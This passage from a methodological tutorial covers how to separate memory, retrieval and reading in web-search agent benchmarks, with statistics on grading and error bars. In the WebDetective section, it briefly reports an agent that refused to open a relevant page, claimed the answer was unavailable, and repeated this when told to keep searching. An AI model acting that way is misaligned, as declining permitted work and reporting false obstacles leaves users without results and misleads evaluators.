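The third check uses the search log. For each query, the tester looks for the first place where its key information appeared. Fan and colleagues call a query model-originated if that place was the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it was a search result. In the DiCaprio example, the queries might look like this:

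| Query | First appearance of the key information |
|---|---|
| DiCaprio best actor Oscar date | The question |
| Costume design Oscar 2000 ceremony | The model's reasoning, after it read the date of his win and subtracted 16 |
| *Topsy-Turvy* costume designer | A search result about the 2000 ceremony |
| Lindy Hemming Oscar, as the very first query | The model's memory |

Only the last query clearly tests a remembered answer. The second query is what a good search agent should try next, but the year 2000 first appears in the model's reasoning, so a simple count would attribute it to the model. Four labels are better than two, with terms from the question and calculated values counted separately.

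More than half of the queries were model-originated in every model that Fan and colleagues traced. The share grew as the search went on, reaching 70–80% according to *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, The Decoder's news report on the study. Some of these queries must have tested remembered names, but others may have followed from what the model had just read.

Fan and colleagues also measured how often a model used supporting evidence after retrieving it. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. A model may have a good reason to ignore a page, such as having already settled that clue, or it may return to the page after more than three rounds. Even so, rates below a third suggest that many failures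 happen after the model has retrieved the right page, and retrieval loss would count these as search failures.

### Questions that depend on the last 90 days

The checks so far look for signs that the answer to an old question came from the model's memory. Another approach is to write questions about facts that appeared after the model's training. Lin and colleagues did this with new scientific papers, and Fan and colleagues wrote 335 such questions for LiveBrowseComp.

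They started from databases that record new events, including films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and kept only events from the previous 90 days. They removed famous events, because developers may add major news to a model soon after it happens. They also removed events whose details might still change, such as a film's total earnings. Among films, they preferred those with few ratings and no box-office revenue.

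One question begins with a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. It then asks when a vulnerability of the same type, with a severity score 0.7 points higher, appeared in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, but a solver has to look up the severity score of the 2026 vulnerability to identify the older one.

Three people checked whether each recent fact was necessary by looking for older pages that could be used instead. Three others tried to solve the question with web search, and it was dropped if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

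Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, their average accuracy over four attempts was much lower than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
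| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper's summary describes the drop as 25–40 points, but the two DeepSeek models lost less than 25. The summary also claims that a model's rank on older question sets no longer reliably predicts its rank here. Some models do change rank a lot, such as DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth, but the same three models lead on both sets. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart is 0.87.

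#### Did the scores fall because memory no longer helped?

Recent, obscure facts may be harder to find because fewer pages mention them and search engines may not have indexed those pages yet. To test this, Fan and colleagues had people who had not written any of the questions try both sets with web search. Participants could give up on a question only after two hours. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about as long on each set.

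This is good evidence against a large difference in difficulty, although the paper doesn't state how many questions the percentages are based on. The evidence also can't rule out problems that affect only models. All the models used the same search service, which may cover new pages less well than the search engines people use. A model may also put the wrong year in its queries because its training data ends in an earlier year.

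The models' scores also don't show that confirming remembered answers accounts for the whole drop. If it did, models that knew more of the BrowseComp answers should have lost more. MiniMax M2.5 had a closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% and Kimi K2.5 had 19.7%, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount (32.4 and 30.1 points). However, memory may also help in ways that closed-book answers don't measure, such as knowing which websites or organizations to look at first.

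A tester can get some of the same benefit from old questions by keeping only those that the model misses in every closed-book attempt. MiniMax missed 55.5% of the questions this way. With tools, it solved 73.0% of all the questions in at least one of four attempts. If that includes every question it had solved closed-book, then tools let it solve another 28.5% of the full set, or about 51% of the questions it had missed. The 51% is a better indication of what the model can find than the 73.0%, though it may still remember some of the hops.

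### LiveNewsBench: recent but well-known events

Writing obscure questions by hand is slow. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) instead used GPT-5.1 to write questions from groups of news articles about the same event. They took the events from Wikipedia's list of major news, so most are far better known than those in LiveBrowseComp. GPT-5.1 then answered each question again from the articles, and they dropped any question whose new answer differed from the original. A person checked the remaining questions, rejecting about 15%, until 200 had passed. These questions cover events in November and December 2025.

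Each model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages:

| Model | No search | With search | Search gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | 46.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 |

The closed-book scores are much lower than on older sets. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46.5% of the hard SealQA questions and 74.3% of those in FreshQA, another test of current knowledge. But a closed-book score of 20.5% is still ten times the highest on LiveBrowseComp, because models can sometimes guess the news. One question asks which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock said to be used for drug smuggling. Several models correctly guessed the CIA, given its history of covert operations abroad.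 A question therefore has to be about a recent event and have an answer that is hard to guess.

Zhang and colleagues take the improvement from extra searches as proof that the questions need several hops. When they raised the limit from one search to seven, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning rose from 20.0% to 84.5%. But some models, including DeepSeek's, often failed because they broke the one-search rule. GPT-4.1 scored 62.5% with one search and gained only 4 points when allowed seven. Many of the questions may therefore need only one search, followed by some reading.

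Technical problems also affected the search scores. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for its tool calls in 44% of samples, which helps explain its small search gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the search tool that Zhang and colleagues built but 40.0% with Anthropic's own. The tester should check the log for failed calls before concluding from a small search gain on new questions that a model depends on memory.

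### WebDetective: hiding the path

New questions show whether a model can find facts it doesn't know, but most of them still describe what to look for. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, wanted to test whether models can work out the path for themselves. They distinguish three ways to ask about the same person, the Australian footballer and radio presenter Graham Cornes:

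- "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists the hops in order. HotpotQA questions are often like this.
- A question about a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate, gives a set of clues. BrowseComp questions are like this.
- "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" gives no hint of the path.

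On the real Wikipedia, the last question needs only one hop, because Kane's page names his father, Graham. Song and colleagues therefore hid this link in the controlled copy of Wikipedia they built for their test set, WebDetective. They found a longer route through Wikipedia's links, from Kane to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, to her husband Graham. They masked each name everywhere except on the page before it in the chain, so an agent can read Nicole's name only on Chad's page and Graham's only on Nicole's.

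A question passed the check only if Qwen3-235B failed to answer it without the evidence, answered it correctly with all the evidence, and failed again when any one piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200, most of which need two or three hops.

#### A trace through the Cornes family

A successful agent opens Kane's page and finds no father listed, but sees that he has a brother, Chad. Since brothers usually share a father, it opens Chad's page, where it finds his stepmother, Nicole. Her page lists Graham as her husband. The agent then has to infer that Graham is Chad's father, and so also Kane's. This is the most likely conclusion, though the two could be half-brothers with different fathers.

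Song and colleagues also describe an agent that found Chad's name but refused to open his page. It reported that the answer wasn't available and repeated this when told to keep searching. Without the masking, it might have found or remembered Graham's name some other way, which would have hidden its inability to follow the path.

The masking doesn't remove what a model remembers, though. The 2025 version of *Demystifying Deep Search* claimed that a correct answer guarantees the agent found the full path. The 2026 version drops this sentence and gives credit for combining search with memory. It also accepts other routes if a language model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited.

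#### Separate scores for finding, using and declining

For each hop, Song and colleagues check whether the agent opened the page with the needed fact. If it didn't, they ask the model about that fact directly, for example who Kane Cornes's brother is. The agent has enough evidence if it found or could recall every fact in the chain, or if it found another sufficient route to the answer.

Let $S$ be the questions for which the agent had enough evidence and $I$ the rest. Let $A$ be the questions it tried to answer, $C$ those it answered correctly, and $D$ those it declined. With $|S|$ for the number of questions in $S$, and $\cap$ for questions that belong to both groups, the two main scores are

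$$\text{F1}_{\text{use}}=\frac{2\,|C\cap S|}{|S|+|A|}\qquad\qquad \text{F1}_{\text{decline}}=\frac{2\,|D\cap I|}{|I|+|D|}$$

Each is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall, in simplified form. The first is high when the agent answers correctly if and only if it has enough evidence, and the second is high when it declines if and only if it lacks evidence.

Song and colleagues combine them into a generation score:

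$$\text{generation score}=\frac{\text{F1}_{\text{use}}+\text{F1}_{\text{decline}}}{2}\times\frac{|S|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of questions. The last factor stops an agent from scoring well by searching very little and declining every question. For Grok-4, the result is (56.19 + 37.63)/2 × 0.74, or 34.7%.

The separate scores are easier to interpret. These are for seven of the 25 models tested, all from 2025:

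| Model | Enough evidence | F1 for using it | F1 for declining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 48.5% | 28.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 24.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 53.5% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% | 13.5% |

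Tongyi DeepResearch, which has the highest FRAMES score listed earlier, answered fewer than one in five questions correctly on this test. This may be partly because the test limited every model to 40 tool calls and about 32,000 tokens of context.

Because there are 200 questions, the percentages can be converted to the number of questions in each group. GPT-5 had enough evidence for 158 questions and declined 3, so it tried to answer 197. An F1 of 49.6% for using evidence means it answered 88 of the 158 correctly, because 2 × 88/(158 + 197) = 49.6%. It got 101 right in total, so it answered the other 13 without enough evidence. Of its 99 failures, 70 were on questions for which it had enough evidence.

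The same calculation gives a very different result for GPT-OSS-120B, which had enough evidence for only 11 of its 48 correct answers. In the controlled Wikipedia, the answer appears only at the end of the path, so the model probably remembered or guessed most of the other 37. Kimi K2 (the September 2025 version) had the same accuracy, 24.0%, but had enough evidence for 53.0% of the questions.

GPT-5 failed 70 times despite having enough evidence, which supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that using evidence is a bigger problem than finding it. But some of these failures resemble the compositionality gap rather than reading failures, because "enough evidence" includes facts that the model could recall only when asked about them separately.

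To separate these causes, Song and colleagues asked each model the question again, giving it only the useful pages it had visited. If the model now answered correctly, the rest of its search had probably misled it. If it still failed, it hadn't combined the pages with what it could recall. This second problem was more common by about 10 points on average, but the average includes GPT-OSS-120B, for which the difference was 100 points. Among the five most accurate models, being misled was at least as common. GPT-5 was misled in 32.9% of cases and failed to combine the information in 17.7%.

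The score for declining can reward an agent that stops searching too early. For example, if the agent that stopped after finding Chad can't recall the rest of the family when asked, declining counts as the right decision, even though one more click would have helped. A tester should therefore read this score together with the share of questions for which the agent had enough evidence. Doubao 1.6 Flash has the best score for declining but the lowest accuracy in the table.

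### What each check costs and when to use it

| Check | What it costs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Several closed-book attempts | A few short answers per question, with no documents | Always, and again for every new model |
| Tracing queries | Time to label the queries in an existing log | When the closed-book pass@k is high, or to explain a surprising search score |
| Removing evidence | A second full search run, and a fixed collection with marked evidence | When the model knows many answers and the tester wants to see how it reacts to missing support |
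| Recent questions | New questions every few months | When users will ask about new or private facts |
| A controlled Wikipedia | Software to mask the pages, and people to check each chain | When developers want to know why an agent fails to find its own path |

The cost of recent questions depends on who writes them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a LiveNewsBench release with more than 1,000 questions costs about $700, because a model does most of the work of producing them. LiveBrowseComp paid its annotators about $9.60 an hour, and a question passed the difficulty check only after three of them had each spent 30 minutes without solving it. Those attempts cost about $4,800 for the 335 questions, not counting the writing, the other checks or the rejected questions. Reviewing WebDetective's chains took about 20 hours.

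Most testers can start with the closed-book attempts and trace the search queries for a sample of about 50 correct answers, including some that the model never got right closed-book. If many of the first queries already contain the answer, a set of recent questions is worth the money. LiveBrowseComp depends on facts from early 2026, which a model trained later that year may have learned, so testers need to measure the newer model's closed-book score before relying on the 2% figure.

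## Grading the answers and computing the gaps

After running all three conditions, the tester has to mark every answer right or wrong before computing the gaps between their scores. The choice of grading method can change a score by more than search does.

### Exact match, F1 and model graders

Suppose a model answers the DiCaprio question with "Lindy Hemming won for *Topsy-Turvy*", and the correct answer is "Lindy Hemming". Exact match marks the reply wrong because of the extra words. F1 gives it 57 out of 100, because two of its five words are in the correct answer (precision 2/5) and it includes every word of the correct answer (recall 1). A model grader that checks whether the reply gives the correct answer marks it right.

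Many question sets use the versions of exact match and F1 from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several accepted answers, the reply gets its best score against any of them. When one person's answers were scored against other people's, they got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8 by F1. The mismatches came mostly from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

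F1 can also give a wrong answer more credit than a right one. If the question were when the earlier ceremony took place, "March 26, 2001" would score 67, because it shares two of three words with the correct date, March 26, 2000. The correct sentence about Hemming scores only 57. "Lindy Hemming or Janty Yates" also scores 57, though it leaves open which of the two is correct.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared exact match, F1 and model graders with human judgment. They had eight models answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and two other reading comprehension datasets, and marked 1,288 of the answers by hand. Their marks had a correlation of 0.22 with exact match, 0.40 with F1 and 0.85 with the best model grader, Qwen 2.5 72B.

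The difference between grading methods was largest for models that answer in full sentences. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match, 26.1 by F1 and between 84.6% and 89.0% with three model graders. Gemma 2 9B, which kept closer to the expected wording, scored 49.3 points higher than Mixtral by exact match but only 4.1 points higher with Qwen as the grader.

Model graders make mistakes too. The one that Ho and colleagues preferred had a correlation of only 0.35 with human marks on questions about occupations. Asked what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, one model listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. The correct answer is just "actor". The grader accepted the list, but the human marker did not.

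A grader also can't do much about errors in the answer key. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions for human marking and dropped 39 because the official answers were wrong.

#### When the grader disagrees with the answer key

Model graders are more accurate when given the correct answer, but they don't always follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by the new key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected replies that matched the new key, because they contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

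This matters for two kinds of test. If a tester alters a fact in the gold documents to see whether the model uses them, the grader may reject the expected altered answer. If a question asks about the situation on a past date, the grader may use the current answer as the correct one. Detailed instructions and solved examples did not fix the problem, but a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering did much better than the ordinary version. Testers planning either kind of test would do well to try the grader on a few altered answers first.

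### Why every condition needs the same grader

The Mixtral scores show that grading closed-book answers by exact match and search answers with a model grader could produce a search gain of 80 points even if search improved none of the answers.

Switching to a different model grader can also change the scores. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), three other models regraded 3,384 short, unambiguous answers from web-browsing agents. They agreed with the original grades more than 98.7% of the time and moved the overall score by at most 0.8 points. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which graded agents' work on coding tasks, a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. A shift of that size in only one condition would be larger than many of the gains from search.

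Even a single grader can be unfair if the style of the answers changes between conditions. A model may give a bare name from memory but a full sentence after reading several pages, and exact match would then make search look harmful. The prompt should ask for a short final answer on its own line in every condition, and the grader should see only that line, the question and the correct answer. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the grader's marks correlated slightly better with human marks when it didn't see the source documents.

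To see what grading errors do to the gaps, let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $m$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

If the grader's error rates $m$ and $f$ are the same in two conditions, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$. With both rates at 2%, a true retrieval loss of 20 points is measured as 19.2, a small error. Reading loss is more sensitive to these errors because the tester subtracts the oracle score from 100% instead of from another measured score. If the true oracle accuracy is 96%, the measured accuracy is 94.2%, and the reading loss grows from 4 points to 5.8.

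Checking the grader means having people mark perhaps 100 answers from each condition and comparing the grader's error rates across conditions. A high correlation with human scores isn't enough, because on a scale of several points, a grader that always gives one point too many correlates perfectly with human scores even though every score is wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model graders and found that 36 correlated strongly with people, but only 27 also agreed with them about as well as people agree with each other.

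### The three subtractions on CORTEXBench

*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORTEXBench, a newer set for which eight models have scores in all three conditions. GPT-5.4 wrote its 917 Chinese questions, each from two web documents on different subjects. Of these, 320 are bridge questions and 597 are comparison questions.

Each question has its own fixed collection of 6,000 documents, including the two gold ones. A search returns up to five passages, each at most 512 tokens long. Gan and colleagues tested the models with one search and with up to three, which they call multi-search.

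These are the results for two of the models, with the gaps based on repeated search:

| | GPT-5.4, bridge | GPT-5.4, comparison | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bridge | Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 47.2% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 58.4% | 48.4% | 65.7% | 54.1% |
| Repeated search | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 40.4% |
| Oracle | 96.1% | 94.5% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Search gain | 13.7 | 19.3 | 24.4 | 16.1 |
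| Retrieval loss | 35.2 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 25.2 |
| Reading loss | 3.9 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.4 answers nearly every question when it has the gold documents, so almost all of its remaining failures on bridge questions come from retrieval loss (35.2 points, against 3.9 for reading loss). A developer should improve its searches or allow more than three. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on comparison questions, reading loss is larger than retrieval loss (34.4 points against 25.2), so it would still get about a third of the questions wrong with perfect retrieval.

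The type of question doesn't explain this difference, since GPT-5.4's reading loss on comparison questions is only 5.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.7% of the comparison questions correctly with the same documents, so at most about 4% of them can be unanswerable. Faulty documents can therefore explain at most about 4 of Gemini's 34.4 points.

One possible cause is that about 10% of the questions contain a deliberate factual error, and a model gets the point only if it identifies the error. If Gemini tends to answer these questions without challenging the error, that could account for up to about 10 points. This failure would need a different remedy from a failure to combine two documents. Gan and colleagues do not report results for these questions separately.

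GPT-5.4 also wrote the questions and graded the answers. Its high oracle score is probably not just the result of bias towards its own answers, because models from other companies came close to it. Its closed-book score of 47.2% on bridge questions is harder to interpret, because it is 11.9 points above the next-best model's. GPT-5.4 may know more, or it may have written questions that it can easily answer. Ho and colleagues found that models rarely marked their own wrong answers as correct when given the right answer, but they did not test GPT-5.4. Regrading the answers with another model would be an easy check.

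The other six models mostly resemble GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro is the only other model with a larger reading loss than retrieval loss, on both types of question.

#### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with more searches

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.2 points lower on bridge questions and 13.7 points lower on comparison questions when it was allowed up to three searches instead of one. Gan and colleagues suggest that its first query was already very good and that later queries brought in distracting text.

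The paper's figures don't fit this explanation well. With one search, Gemini's results included at least one of the two gold documents for 46.0% of the comparison questions. With repeated search, the figure was 12.6%, even though it was supposed to count documents found in any of the searches. Later searches can add distractors, but they can't remove a document that the first search found. So the first search in the repeated run must already have been much worse, or the count is wrong. The instructions for repeated search may have led the model to write vaguer first queries or to ask for fewer results.

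The 12.6% is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 40.4%. Even if the model correctly answered every question with a gold document in the results (12.6%) and every question it could answer closed-book (24.3%), its accuracy would be at most 36.9%. The remaining correct answers must have come from other documents in the collection, lucky guesses, or questions where the software missed a gold document. There are signs of bookkeeping errors elsewhere. Gemini's overall one-search score is 58.1% when calculated from the results by question type, but 49.8% when calculated from a breakdown by how closely the two subjects are related.

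To find the cause, a tester could start the repeated run with the exact results of the single search and let the model continue. If accuracy still fell, the later searches would be the cause. Without that test, Gemini's retrieval loss on comparison questions could be 25.2 points, based on repeated searches, or 11.5, based on one. The reading loss is larger in either case.

### What the totals hide

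Subtracting totals shows only the net difference between two conditions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each condition, with these invented results:

| Closed-book | Search | Oracle | Questions | Likely causes | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 30 | The model knows the answer or can guess it | Remove a gold document, or replace the names with invented ones |
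| wrong | right | right | 25 | Search supplied a missing fact, helped the model combine known facts, or confirmed a half-remembered answer | Ask about each hop separately, and repeat the closed-book run |
| wrong | wrong | right | 20 | Search missed a gold document, or the model overlooked it among other pages | Look for the gold documents in the log. If they are all there, ask again with only those |
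| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | Search found a clearer page or a leaked answer, or the gold documents are insufficient | Read the page that the answer came from, then the gold documents |
| right | wrong | right | 5 | Other pages misled the model, or it dropped its answer when it found no support | Ask again without the misleading pages |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 15 | The model can't combine the facts, or the answer key or grading is wrong | Have a person answer from the gold documents. If that works, give the model one intermediate step |
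| right | right | wrong | 0 | The gold documents are damaged, out of date or too long | Check the exact text that the model received |
| right | wrong | wrong | 0 | The closed-book answer was a lucky guess, or the answer key is out of date | Repeat the closed-book run, and check the key against the documents |

The model scored 35% closed-book, 60% with search and 80% with the gold documents, so the retrieval loss is 20 points. This is a net figure, because the model got 25 questions (20 + 5) right with the gold documents but wrong with search, and 5 right with search but wrong with the gold documents.

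These groups call for different work. The 20 questions in the third row need better searching or better use of the search results. The 5 that the model could answer from memory need a model that is harder to mislead. The 5 that it answered only with search probably don't point to a retrieval problem, so the tester should check their gold documents first.

The 20-point reading loss comes from the 15 questions the model always missed and the 5 it could answer only with search.

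Matching results by question also shows which retrieval failures lower accuracy. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied the effect of replacing BM25 with newer retrievers on HotpotQA. For 143 questions, one of these retrievers, BGE, missed relevant passages that BM25 had found. The model had already got 119 of those questions wrong with BM25's passages, so losing the evidence couldn't lower its score on them. It had answered the other 24 correctly with BM25's passages but got them all wrong with BGE's.

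### Error bars

A test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and the 95% confidence interval as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\qquad p\pm1.96\times\text{SE}$$

| Test | Accuracy | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
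| Bamboogle | 50% | 125 | ±9 points |
| FRAMES | 70% | 824 | ±3 points |
| CORTEXBench, bridge questions | 60.9% | 320 | ±5 points |

To halve the margin, a tester needs four times as many questions.

The formula works badly near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 2 of 125 questions right from memory, the formula gives 1.6% ± 2.2 percentage points, a range that includes negative accuracies. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses for its scores, always stays between 0% and 100%. For this example, it runs from 0.4% to 5.6%.

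The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If several questions are about the same person or document, a model that knows the subject may get them all right, so the set provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller groups related questions into clusters and includes the correlations within each cluster in the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. CORTEXBench's 917 questions come from 42 keywords, about 22 questions each, so its true margins could be much wider than the ±5 above.

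A margin of error covers only chance. It doesn't include the effects of a generous grader, a leaked answer or a missing table.

### Comparing two conditions question by question

In the invented example, the model scores 80% in the oracle condition and 60% with search. It answered the same 100 questions both times, and the hard ones tend to be hard in both conditions. A paired comparison takes this into account. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of 100 questions would ignore it and give a difference of 20 ± 12 points.

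Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model got right only in the oracle condition and $c$ the number it got right only with search, leaving the closed-book results aside. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

With $b=25$, $c=5$ and $n=100$, the standard error is 5.1 points, so the retrieval loss is 20 ± 10 points. This margin is smaller and requires no extra questions.

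McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 70 questions with the same result in both conditions, because they reveal nothing about which condition is better. If the two conditions were equally good, the other 30 should split about evenly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* gives the formula:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|25-5|-1)^2}{30}\approx12.0$$

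A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. When few questions differ, an exact version of the test is better. It treats each differing question as a coin toss, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains. The chance that 30 tosses split 25 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.03%, so the retrieval loss is almost certainly not just luck.

A large gap on a small question set can easily be due to chance. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on German questions with incomplete documents. Gemini scored 14.3 points lower, but an exact test gave a p-value of 0.39, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. These two figures are consistent with a test of 28 questions, in which GPT-4o mini alone answered 8 correctly and Gemini alone answered 4 correctly.

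A reader who has only the total scores can't run the test but can work out limits on the margin of error. Suppose a model scores 80% in one setting and 60% with search on the same 100 questions. Switching to search could have lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost as many as 40 and gained 20. The margin of error on the 20-point difference is therefore between ±8 and ±15 points.

By the same reasoning, if the results differ on 30% of the questions, as in the example, a test needs about 230 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and about 930 for a 5-point gap. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are needed for a 3-point difference between two models, under somewhat different assumptions.

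Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Eight models form 28 pairs, so even if they were all equally good, one or two pairs would probably look significantly different at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for this before claiming a ranking.

### Repeated runs

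Some of the differences between conditions come from the model's own inconsistency. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, both with search and with the gold documents. On average, it will get 9 questions right with the gold documents but wrong with search, and another 9 right with search but wrong with the gold documents, even though the two conditions are equally good. The 5 questions in the invented example that it got right with search but wrong with the gold documents could therefore all be noise. If the model has a 50% chance on each question in all three conditions, the eight patterns in the table are equally likely and none of the diagnoses is meaningful.

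Search is another source of variation between runs. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.5 ran twice with identical settings. Only about half of the first 50 pages from one run also appeared in the other.

Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Repeating the run reduces only the second part. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can bring the reduction close to two-thirds, but only adding questions can reduce the rest.

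When each question is run several times, the tester should average its results under each condition, subtract one average from the other, and compute the standard error from these per-question differences. Treating four answers to each of 100 questions as 400 separate results would make the margin of error too small. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, is not a good substitute for repeated runs because it can change the model's accuracy. Miller shows that it can also increase the part of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

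To sort questions into the eight patterns, the tester needs a rule for mixed results across repeated attempts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of models judging whether research ideas are new, used a strict rule to identify cases where retrieved papers had misled a model. It kept only those where the model was right in all three attempts without the papers and wrong in all three with them. A rule like this leaves many questions unsorted, but the ones it does sort are worth reading closely. Running the oracle condition twice is a useful control, because differences between two identical runs show how much noise to expect.

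### How to judge a published claim

Before accepting a claim such as "search adds 30 points" or "retrieval is the bottleneck", a reader can check the following:

- The model is the same in every condition. If the search score comes from a version with extra training, the training may explain part of the gain. An oracle score from another model can't be used for the retrieval loss.
- The questions are the same. If some searches crashed and those questions were dropped, they should be missing from the other scores too.
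- One grader marked all the answers, with the same instructions and the same required answer format.
- The model had the same reasoning budget, including the setting for written reasoning, the limit on its length, and any calculator or code tool.
- Each score uses the same number of attempts, combined in the same way. Average accuracy can't be subtracted from pass@4.
- For a claim about the bottleneck, there is an oracle score, and someone has checked that the gold documents contain the answers and fit in the context window.
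- The search settings are public, including the search engine, the number of searches allowed and any check for leaked answers. A retrieval loss measured with a limit of three searches may shrink with a limit of thirty.
- The gap is larger than its margin of error, preferably from a paired comparison. If the results for each question are public, readers can calculate this themselves and see which questions were won and lost.
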